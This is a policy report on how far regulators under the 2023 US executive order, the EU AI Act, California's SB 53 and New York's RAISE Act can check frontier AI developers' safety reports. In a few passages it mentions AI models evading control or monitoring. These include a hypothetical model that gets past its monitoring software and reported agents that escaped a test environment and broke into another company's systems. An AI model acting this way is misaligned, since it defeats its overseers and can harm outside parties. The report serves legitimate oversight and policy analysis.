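# How far authorities can check frontier AI developers' reports under the 2023 US executive order, the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

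## What a reporting law needs before a report can be checked

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies build them by using huge amounts of data to adjust billions of numerical parameters, called weights. The models can write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They might also help someone make a biological weapon, or act against the wishes of the people running them. Between 2023 and 2025, governments adopted four legal measures to make the companies report on such dangers: President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

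The reports describe how a company tests its models, what the tests found and what the company does about the findings. The company writes the report and runs the tests itself, usually on a model that only its own staff can fully examine. An official needs something besides the report to check whether it is true, and the four instruments differ a good deal in what they provide.

Only two of the four measures, the AI Act and SB 53, bind developers in December 2026. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The AI Act has applied in stages since August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year before the European Commission could enforce them. Amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines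 Introduces New Rules*. SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it, and the law firm Davis Polk dates the final version to March 2026.

| Instrument | Adopted | In force | Status, December 2026 | Who receives the reports |
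|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | US Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 13 June 2024 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | In force, amended July 2026 | AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
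| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

### Who has to report, and about what

All four instruments identify developers by the amount of computing used to make a model, counted in arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's computing threshold. The executive order, in the Federal Register (2023), set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both figures were meant to apply only until the Department of Commerce chose its own. The two state laws, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keep the 10^26 threshold and also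 count later training, so a model can cross it months after its developer finished the first version.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the most strictly regulated class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general American threshold. The provider (the Act's word for the developer) can argue that its model does not belong there.

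California and New York add a revenue threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, their written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and only they face the main penalties. Smaller frontier developers may not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but Davis Polk points out that New York's law provides no way to enforce that ban against them. California's penalty clause has the same gap. A well-funded start-up could fall into it, since it can pay for a very large training run long before its revenue passes $500 million.

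California and New York both define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The EU uses the term systemic risk, which covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has no casualty or dollar threshold.

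The developer itself holds the number that determines whether a law applies to it. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions, aiming for ones that parties other than the developer can verify. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### Why authorities depend on developers

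Once a model is on sale, an authority has evidence besides the developer's report, such as customer complaints, researchers' tests, and the work of journalists and competitors looking for faults. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that the public record rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

Most of these outside sources are missing for internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model, whether or not the model is ever released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that internal use produces no outside signals, and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to release it. The paper also suggests that the risks can be higher in internal use, because companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request,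 and an internal model may have permission to change code or launch training runs. Internal use is also substantial. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem that follows from this. An authority can demand documents only from a company it knows to be covered, about a model it knows exists, but the company holds the information needed to establish both (training computation, capabilities and actual use). They contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing starts. Authorities can get some of the information in other ways. Employees can disclose it, and New York will require large developers to register, though its register will list companies and not the models they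 run internally.

The laws mostly require more reporting instead. California and New York both require large developers to send a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (an internal-use summary), normally every three months. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office a Model Report, which details a model's systemic risks, but Kwon and Casper note that this duty depends on placing the model on the market.

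### Duties to report and powers to check

A duty to report, a duty to report truthfully, and a power to check whether a report is true (here called a verification power) are three separate things. SB 53 contains the first two. Large developers must send their internal-use summaries, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, so officials who want to investigate would have to find the power in some other statute.

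A ban on false statements partly substitutes for checking reports, since a company's lawyers will probably strike out claims that the company can't support. But a fine deters in proportion to the chance of discovery. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If officials had a one-in-twenty chance of catching a false summary, the expected fine would be at most $50,000, for a company with revenue above $500 million. The damage to the company's reputation could be far larger, but only if someone discovered the false statement.

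A report can also be wrong or nearly empty without breaking any rule on truthfulness. Both state laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that assessed nothing has very little to send under the duty to summarise "any assessment", although it may then be breaking its own framework.

Suppose a company reports that a model it uses internally cannot switch off the software that monitors it. The report could mislead in at least four ways:

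- **An invented result.** The company reports 200 clean trials, and the records show something else.
- **An omitted result.** The company ran two sets of trials, the model got past the monitoring in one, and the report covers only the other.
- **A test never run.** The company states that it followed its framework, but nobody carried out this part of it.
- **A badly designed test.** The 200 trials were real and clean, but the model lacked the tools it has in daily work, so the trials could hardly have failed.

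### Verification powers, from weakest to strongest

An office that can only receive reports is the least able to check them. Its staff can compare a report with earlier ones, the developer's published framework and public information. This may expose a clumsy fabrication or the omission of a test the developer promised in its framework, but it won't expose a lie that is consistent with those sources.

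Follow-up questions help most when the problem is a badly designed test. An honest company will say how many trials it ran, on which version of the model and with which tools, and an expert can judge the answers. Questions help less if the company has decided to deceive, because it will mostly give more false answers. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access to a model. New York's law requires large developers to name a contact person for official inquiries, but that clause doesn't require them to answer.

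A demand for existing documents is stronger, because test logs and internal messages usually date from before anyone drafted the report. An authority can check whether a reported result has a log behind it, and may find omitted results if the demand is broad enough to cover them. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must draw up and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, and an incomplete or false answer can bring a fine. But the request has to specify what the Commission wants, and the company does the searching. Raw test records may also no longer exist, because the two state laws require developers to keep the unredacted originals of published documents for five years but set no such period for those records.

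Testimony under oath can reveal facts that nobody wrote down. Authorities usually obtain it with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, which a court can enforce. An engineer who faces prosecution for lying will find it hard to dodge questions about who ran a test and when, so testimony works well for exposing tests that were never run and results that someone decided to leave out. It does little to expose a design flaw that no witness noticed. Staff can also volunteer information as whistleblowers, and SB 53 protects risk staff who go to the state's Attorney General. Kwon and Casper caution that whistleblowing relies on insiders who recognise a problem, understand its legal significance and accept the risk to their careers.

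Inspecting premises lets authorities search for evidence themselves instead of relying on what the company provides. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists unannounced on-site inspections and entry to business premises among the powers of authorities that police AI systems under EU market-surveillance law. It describes the AI Office's powers over providers of the most capable models as similar, although Articles 91 and 92 cover information and access to the model and do not mention premises. Inspectors could find records that the company failed to hand over, or a model that it never declared. They would need staff who can examine the company's computer systems, because servers look much the same whatever runs on them. Finding evidence that a test took place would not show whether it was well designed.

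Having officials test the model is the best remedy for a badly designed company test, because they can write a better one. Their testing can also reveal a danger that the company hid or never looked for. But a test in November doesn't show what the company's staff saw in March, particularly if they have kept training the model since.

The tester also has to be sure it is dealing with the real model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that cheats by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small models and measured how well an automated auditor could spot the substitution as its access, queries and computing varied. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive. In a separate experiment, on detecting lies by four openly available language models, the first step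 from outputs to internal layers was crucial, while more queries and more computing helped modestly. These are laboratory results on models well short of the frontier, but they suggest that an authority that can only send queries and read replies would struggle to notice cheating. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows much more. It provides for access to weights and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and it lets the Commission require the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do.

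An independent audit is a check of a developer's compliance by an outside party with access to internal records. It comes last because it can combine everything above. An auditor can compare the logs with the model and both with what the staff say, and so could in principle catch all four kinds of misleading report. How much an audit catches in practice depends on its terms. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was done by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that it was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A broad subpoena might well have turned up more.

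A legal requirement could fix the terms, but audit methods are also limited. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They place the best current practice at the first level, propose the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company.

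## The 2023 US executive order and the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule

On paper, Executive Order 14110 gave officials stronger powers to check a developer's report than SB 53 or the RAISE Act later did. These powers came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president compel companies to supply information for national defence. In the fifteen months before President Trump revoked the order, the Department of Commerce used the Act to send AI companies one survey and propose one rule. It seems never to have used the Act's subpoena or inspection powers on those companies.

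### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

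Companies had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how they guarded the weights against theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done to fix those flaws.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, was to write guidance for red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report.

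Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. This would have given officials a rough check on what developers said about training. A cluster at the order's threshold could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, so it would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10^26 operations that brought a model under the order. Real training runs take longer because they achieve only part of the theoretical speed. If a company owned a cluster many times that size and reported no large training run, officials would have had good reason to ask how the cluster was being used.

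### The powers behind the reports

The order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect the "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person, and "take the sworn testimony" of any person (quoted by the Commerce Department in the Federal Register, 2024). Earlier presidential and departmental orders had delegated these powers to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency best known for controlling exports.

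Section 705 therefore lets the government obtain documents and testimony, visit premises and require companies to keep records. The Act doesn't mention testing a product or hiring outside auditors. A lawyer could argue that a model is "property" and that inspecting it includes running it, but Congress wrote the provision with factories in mind, and trying that argument for the first time on a frontier developer would have been bold.

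Officials can use these powers only where "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act, so any inspection must be connected to national defence. The legal dispute over the order came to centre on that condition.

### The January 2024 survey

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. A company that had kept its plans quiet might never have received the survey, which is the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe.

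The public has learned little about the answers because the law makes them confidential. BIS's general survey regulations (Federal Register, 2015) allow disclosure only if a senior official finds that secrecy would harm national defence. An official who wilfully leaks an answer faces up to $10,000 in fines or a year in prison, the same maximum as a company officer who wilfully refuses to answer.

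### The rule that BIS proposed in September 2024

On 11 September 2024, BIS published a draft rule that would replace the single survey with permanent reporting. Any US company, or foreign company operating through a US entity, would have to email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. So would anyone acquiring a large computing cluster. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

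Suppose that in March 2025 a company planned to begin such a training run in August. It would have had to email BIS by 15 April, because the April notice had to list everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer them. BIS would have returned any incomplete answer for correction within 14 days, and repeated this until the answer was complete. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have had seven days to respond and could have asked for more time. If BIS had sent its questions promptly, it could have finished the whole exchange by late June, before training began.

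However, the reporting schedule would have let a company start training before telling BIS. A company that decided on 16 April to start training in May would not have had to report it until 15 July.

The questions had to cover the subjects in the executive order, but BIS wrote that they "may not be limited to" those subjects. The power to ask them was probably the draft's most useful verification tool, because an official who doubted a red-team result could have asked how the company had run the test, and the company would have had to reply. The draft also required a company that had once reported a large training run or cluster to confirm by email, in each of the next seven quarters when it had nothing new to report, that this was so. A prosecutor can use a false confirmation against a company, but often can't use its silence.

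BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computation than the threshold. It estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. The law firm Morrison Foerster had predicted in *The AI Executive Order* in 2023 that some developers would build models just below the threshold to avoid sharing sensitive information, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just within American export limits.

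The draft was weaker on checking companies' answers. It told BIS to send back incomplete answers, and the existing regulations also treat an answer as inadequate if it doesn't address the question or gives totals where BIS asked for specifics. A company could pass these checks with an invented test result. BIS had no duty to compare answers with a company's records, and the draft did not use the Act's power to make companies keep those records. Officials could still have used subpoenas and inspections, but they would have had to suspect a problem first.

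### Models that nobody outside the company could use

Under the draft rule, a training run would have triggered the duty to report whether or not the developer planned to sell or release the model. A company that trained a large model only for its own engineers would still have had to notify BIS. In this respect the draft reached further than the EU's Model Report, which is required only if a model reaches the market. The draft's definition of training also included fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour.

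The proposed rule did not require anyone to assess the risks of internal use. A company might, for example, have let an unreleased model write code and launch experiments on the company's servers. BIS would have learned that the model existed, how the company protected the weights and what red-team testing had found. The company would not have had to consider what the model might do with its access to those servers. BIS could have asked about this, since the rule's list of topics included other information about safety and reliability, and BIS could also ask questions beyond the list. But the company could have truthfully answered that it had made no such assessment.

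### What happened to a company that refused, or lied

BIS's survey regulations (15 CFR Part 702) deal mostly with companies that refuse to respond. If a company does not answer, BIS can subpoena the information. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Wilful failure to comply is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

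The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term and the prospect of contempt are not, because prison falls on individuals and contempt penalties escalate until the company complies. The penalty clause in Part 702 applies to someone who has received a survey or other request, so it would not have covered a company that never sent its first email and therefore received nothing. The Act's separate penalty for wilfully disobeying regulations made under section 705 would probably have closed this drafting gap.

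Part 702 sets no separate penalty for a false answer. A prosecutor could argue that a deliberate lie is not the "complete and adequate response" that the regulations require, but would more likely use the general federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001. That law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme. The speaker need not be under oath, and the maximum sentence is ordinarily five years. A company officer who lied to BIS therefore risked a much longer sentence than one who refused to answer.

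Surveys of this kind typically end with a certification. In the copy of the regulations that BIS publishes online, an authorising official certifies that the answers are complete and correct, "to the best of the person's knowledge". The word "complete" helps investigators because a company that leaves out a bad test result makes a false statement when it certifies its answers as complete. The certification also identifies the official, so investigators know whom to question.

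The certification is weaker because it covers only what the signatory knows. If a safety team finds that a model can get past the company's monitoring but never tells the vice-president who signs the survey, the vice-president can honestly certify a survey that omits the finding. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors would have to show that the vice-president suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. The regulations do not require the signatory to make enquiries or interview the people who ran the tests. However, they list the certification only as a feature of a typical survey, and the 2024 draft left the form of answers to later instructions, so BIS could have asked for a stronger certification.

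It is unknown whether any of these powers would have worked on an AI company. BIS's September 2024 proposal, in describing the bureau's work under the order, mentions the survey but no subpoena, inspection or sworn testimony, and there seems to be no public record of any in the four months that followed. The public might never have learned of a subpoena that a company obeyed, but one that a company fought would have gone to court, where somebody would probably have noticed.

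### Whether the Act stretched this far

Almost as soon as Biden signed the order, critics of the reporting duties objected that the Defense Production Act, a law about supplying the armed forces, could not justify general oversight of AI. Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center. Presidents have mostly used the Act to secure scarce physical goods, such as military equipment, minerals and, in the pandemic, ventilators, and AI was not scarce. Mehra concedes that the wording of section 705 is broad, but argues that the discretion it grants is limited to the Act's purposes, and that the government really wanted the information for future regulation. She adds that a court might apply the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a sweeping new power into an old statute unless Congress clearly granted it.

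The surveys' history gives the critics some support. In 2015 BIS called them "one-time exercises", whereas the 2024 draft would have required companies to report for as long as they trained large models. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, accepts that this was new but thinks it was lawful. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, he replies to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group that had told BIS the Act was for emergencies. He points out that nothing in the Act says a survey must end, and that Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far removed from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis.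 BIS had also already surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

Bullock's argument from the text is stronger. Mehra also attributes to section 4.2 some aims that appear elsewhere in the order. The passages she quotes about fraud, bias and labelling AI content come from the order's opening sections, while section 4.2 refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. BIS also gave military reasons for its draft. It wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough to build into weapons and intelligence equipment, whether attackers could disable them, and whether adversaries could use them. Mehra herself thinks courts would probably accept an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She therefore objects largely to the order's purpose, and much less to compelling developers to report. The major questions argument is harder to dismiss,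 and no court ever ruled on it.

The developers did not raise the legal objection. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked BIS for reports every six months instead of every quarter, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure and verify the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. Read strictly, OpenAI's request would have removed much of the draft rule's value as a check, because a follow-up question about one suspicious answer would not be standardized. But neither company opposed compulsory reporting in principle, and Bullock thought that probably only a company subject to the rule could sue.

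The dispute may still have affected enforcement. As long as companies were willing to answer BIS's questions, nobody had much reason to test its authority. A contested inspection would have given a developer a reason and an opportunity to go to court, where BIS might have lost the whole reporting system.

### Revocation, and what replaced the order

Bullock had expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, before BIS had issued a final rule. The draft seems to have lapsed, since its stated purpose was to carry out the revoked order. It would have become section 702.7 of the regulations, and BIS's online copy stops at 702.6, but that copy is undated and so is weak evidence. BIS does not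 seem to have published a formal withdrawal.

Only Congress can repeal section 705, so the revocation left it in place. A future president could in principle order another survey, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. Congress had renewed it 53 times by late 2023, according to Morrison Foerster.

The Trump administration first concentrated on limiting state laws. The White House's *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2025, directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary government access to advanced models before release and expressly ruled out licensing. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last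 month* (2026) reports that officials would get less time with the models than the 90 days in an earlier outline. Officials can still learn a lot about a model through voluntary access, but they cannot use the arrangement to make a company show them something it has declined to share.

Practice has since become stricter than that order suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe compulsory approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

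### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had published three serious proposals for frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. If enacted, any of them would give Commerce an explicit mandate over AI safety, so the argument about relying on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, would no longer matter.

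The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The think tank FAI notes that the July bill would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft it was based on the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so much state law. None of the three current proposals would displace stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

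The MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. An official who doubted the developer's evidence could withhold approval until the company produced something more convincing, whereas under the 2024 draft rule the official would have had to investigate while the company carried on. Officials would have much less leverage over a model that the company never intends to release. Both the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organisations to check developers, so the quality of the checks would depend heavily on who licenses those organisations and what they may see.

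The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies and have them test models before both internal and external deployment. It deals with internal use more directly than the other two proposals. An on-site evaluator can ask to see the model engineers are currently using, and is more likely than a distant official to hear about one the company has not mentioned. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Officials would need continuing access to records of training and computing use to enforce such limits, because quarterly emails would not be enough. That is much more access than BIS ever asked for.

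Outside groups have pressed for similar checks. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026) in which a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally.

The SAFE draft is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though only one of them is a Republican. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, the evaluators would probably not arrive until the second half of 2028. All three proposals will have to be introduced in the next Congress, because bills that have not passed lapse when the current one ends in January. Until one becomes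 law, federal officials who doubt a developer's safety report have to rely on voluntary access, White House pressure or older statutes, such as the consumer-protection law the Federal Trade Commission used to issue subpoenas in 2026.

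## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes, take a model off the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. As far as the public knows, it has so far only sent questions.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models are in Articles 90 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act, and it exercises most of them through its AI Office. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, left all six articles unchanged. It mainly postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It also gave the AI Office powers to inspect some AI products, but the Office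 has no equivalent powers over the models those products are built on.

### What developers have to document

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The provider must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data.

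Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming), and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show they meet these duties.

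The provider has to hand over its technical documentation only on request, so the Commission's power to request it matters a good deal. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that the enforcement powers apply only from August 2027 to models already on sale before 2 August 2025. Frontier developers replace their models so often that this delay probably shields few important models.

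### Demands for information

Only the Commission can send a request under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, so a national regulator that suspects a breach has to ask the Commission to act. The Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Test logs, internal emails about a result, or a list of every evaluation the company ran on a model would seem to qualify if the Commission can explain why it needs them.

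The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, so it can send the same questions to every developer and compare the replies.

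The company's authorised representatives or its lawyers answer the Commission's questions, and the company remains fully responsible for what its lawyers send. In practice, when the Commission asks about a test with awkward results, it will often receive a lawyer's account of what the engineers remember. Officials can also ask for the underlying records, but they have to know enough about them to describe them.

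### Testing a model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model for two reasons. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. The second is to investigate EU-level systemic risks from a model classified as having systemic risk, and for this the Office doesn't have to request information first. An official who thinks a company's test for cyberattack capability was too easy could therefore go straight to testing the model.

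The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, for either kind of evaluation. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Article 92 does not require the Office to wait for a meeting, although a government that wanted to delay an evaluation might suggest waiting.

The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send queries to a model, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Source code reveals fairly little about a model's behaviour, most of which comes from its weights. The European Commission's implementing regulation also covers the weights, employee-level access, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's internal state while it runs. For example, researchers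 use this last kind of access to suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether it then behaves worse. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, and the provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

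The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous twelve months. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, so a strict ban on such contracts would have left few candidates. The regulation leaves the decision to the Commission, and the provider can object in writing.

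The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt an investigation. Under Article 90, it may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second kind of alert could expose a developer that had not disclosed a model's size. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission may then use any of its powers to investigate. The panel cannot compel a company to provide information, but it can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf if it can show that it needs it. Otherwise, the panel must rely on public evidence and what people choose to tell it.

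### Orders to change or withdraw a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 makes foreign providers appoint a representative in the EU). It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one can face a fine.

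Article 93 does not let the Commission order a provider to comply with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If the AI Office concluded from a company's answers that its safety tests were too weak, the Commission could not, on the wording of Article 93, simply order better tests. It would have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk, fine the company for breaching Article 55, or require it to restrict the model. A fine would probably get the company to improve its tests, but it would take far longer than an order.

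A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. EU competition officials settle many cases this way. The Commission could accept commitments based on a false account of the facts, so the implementing regulation lets it reopen closed proceedings if the decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It can also reopen them if the provider breaks its commitments.

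The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it has opened proceedings. The Commission must have preliminary evidence of an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage. The Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures, so a provider might well argue in court that the Commission cannot give itself this power through procedural rules.

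### Fines and the provider's rights

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a ceiling for fines of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Christoph also gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that withhold information or access, but those figures come from Article 99, which covers AI systems. Article 101 has no lower ceiling for models.

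The Commission can therefore impose the maximum fine for breaking the Act's substantive rules, ignoring a request for information, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, disobeying a measure under Article 93, or refusing access to a model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If a false answer had a one-in-twenty chance of being discovered, the expected fine could reach €30 million, compared with $50,000 on the same calculation for California. The real figure would be lower, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

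The Commission can fine a company under Article 101 only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". Carelessness is therefore enough, whereas American prosecutors would have had to prove that a company officer knowingly lied to the Commerce Department. If a safety team found a problem and nobody told the people answering the Commission's questions, the company would struggle to show that it had taken proper care. In EU competition cases, companies are liable for what their employees do even if senior managers did not know, and judges may well take the same view here. But Article 101 contains no fines or prison sentences for individuals, so an engineer or vice-president has less personal reason to refuse to sign a doubtful answer.

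The consequences are less clear if a provider sends a misleading report without being asked. The clause on misleading information directly follows the one on requests under Article 91, so a court might apply it only to replies to such requests. The Commission can easily address this by requesting the same document under Article 91.

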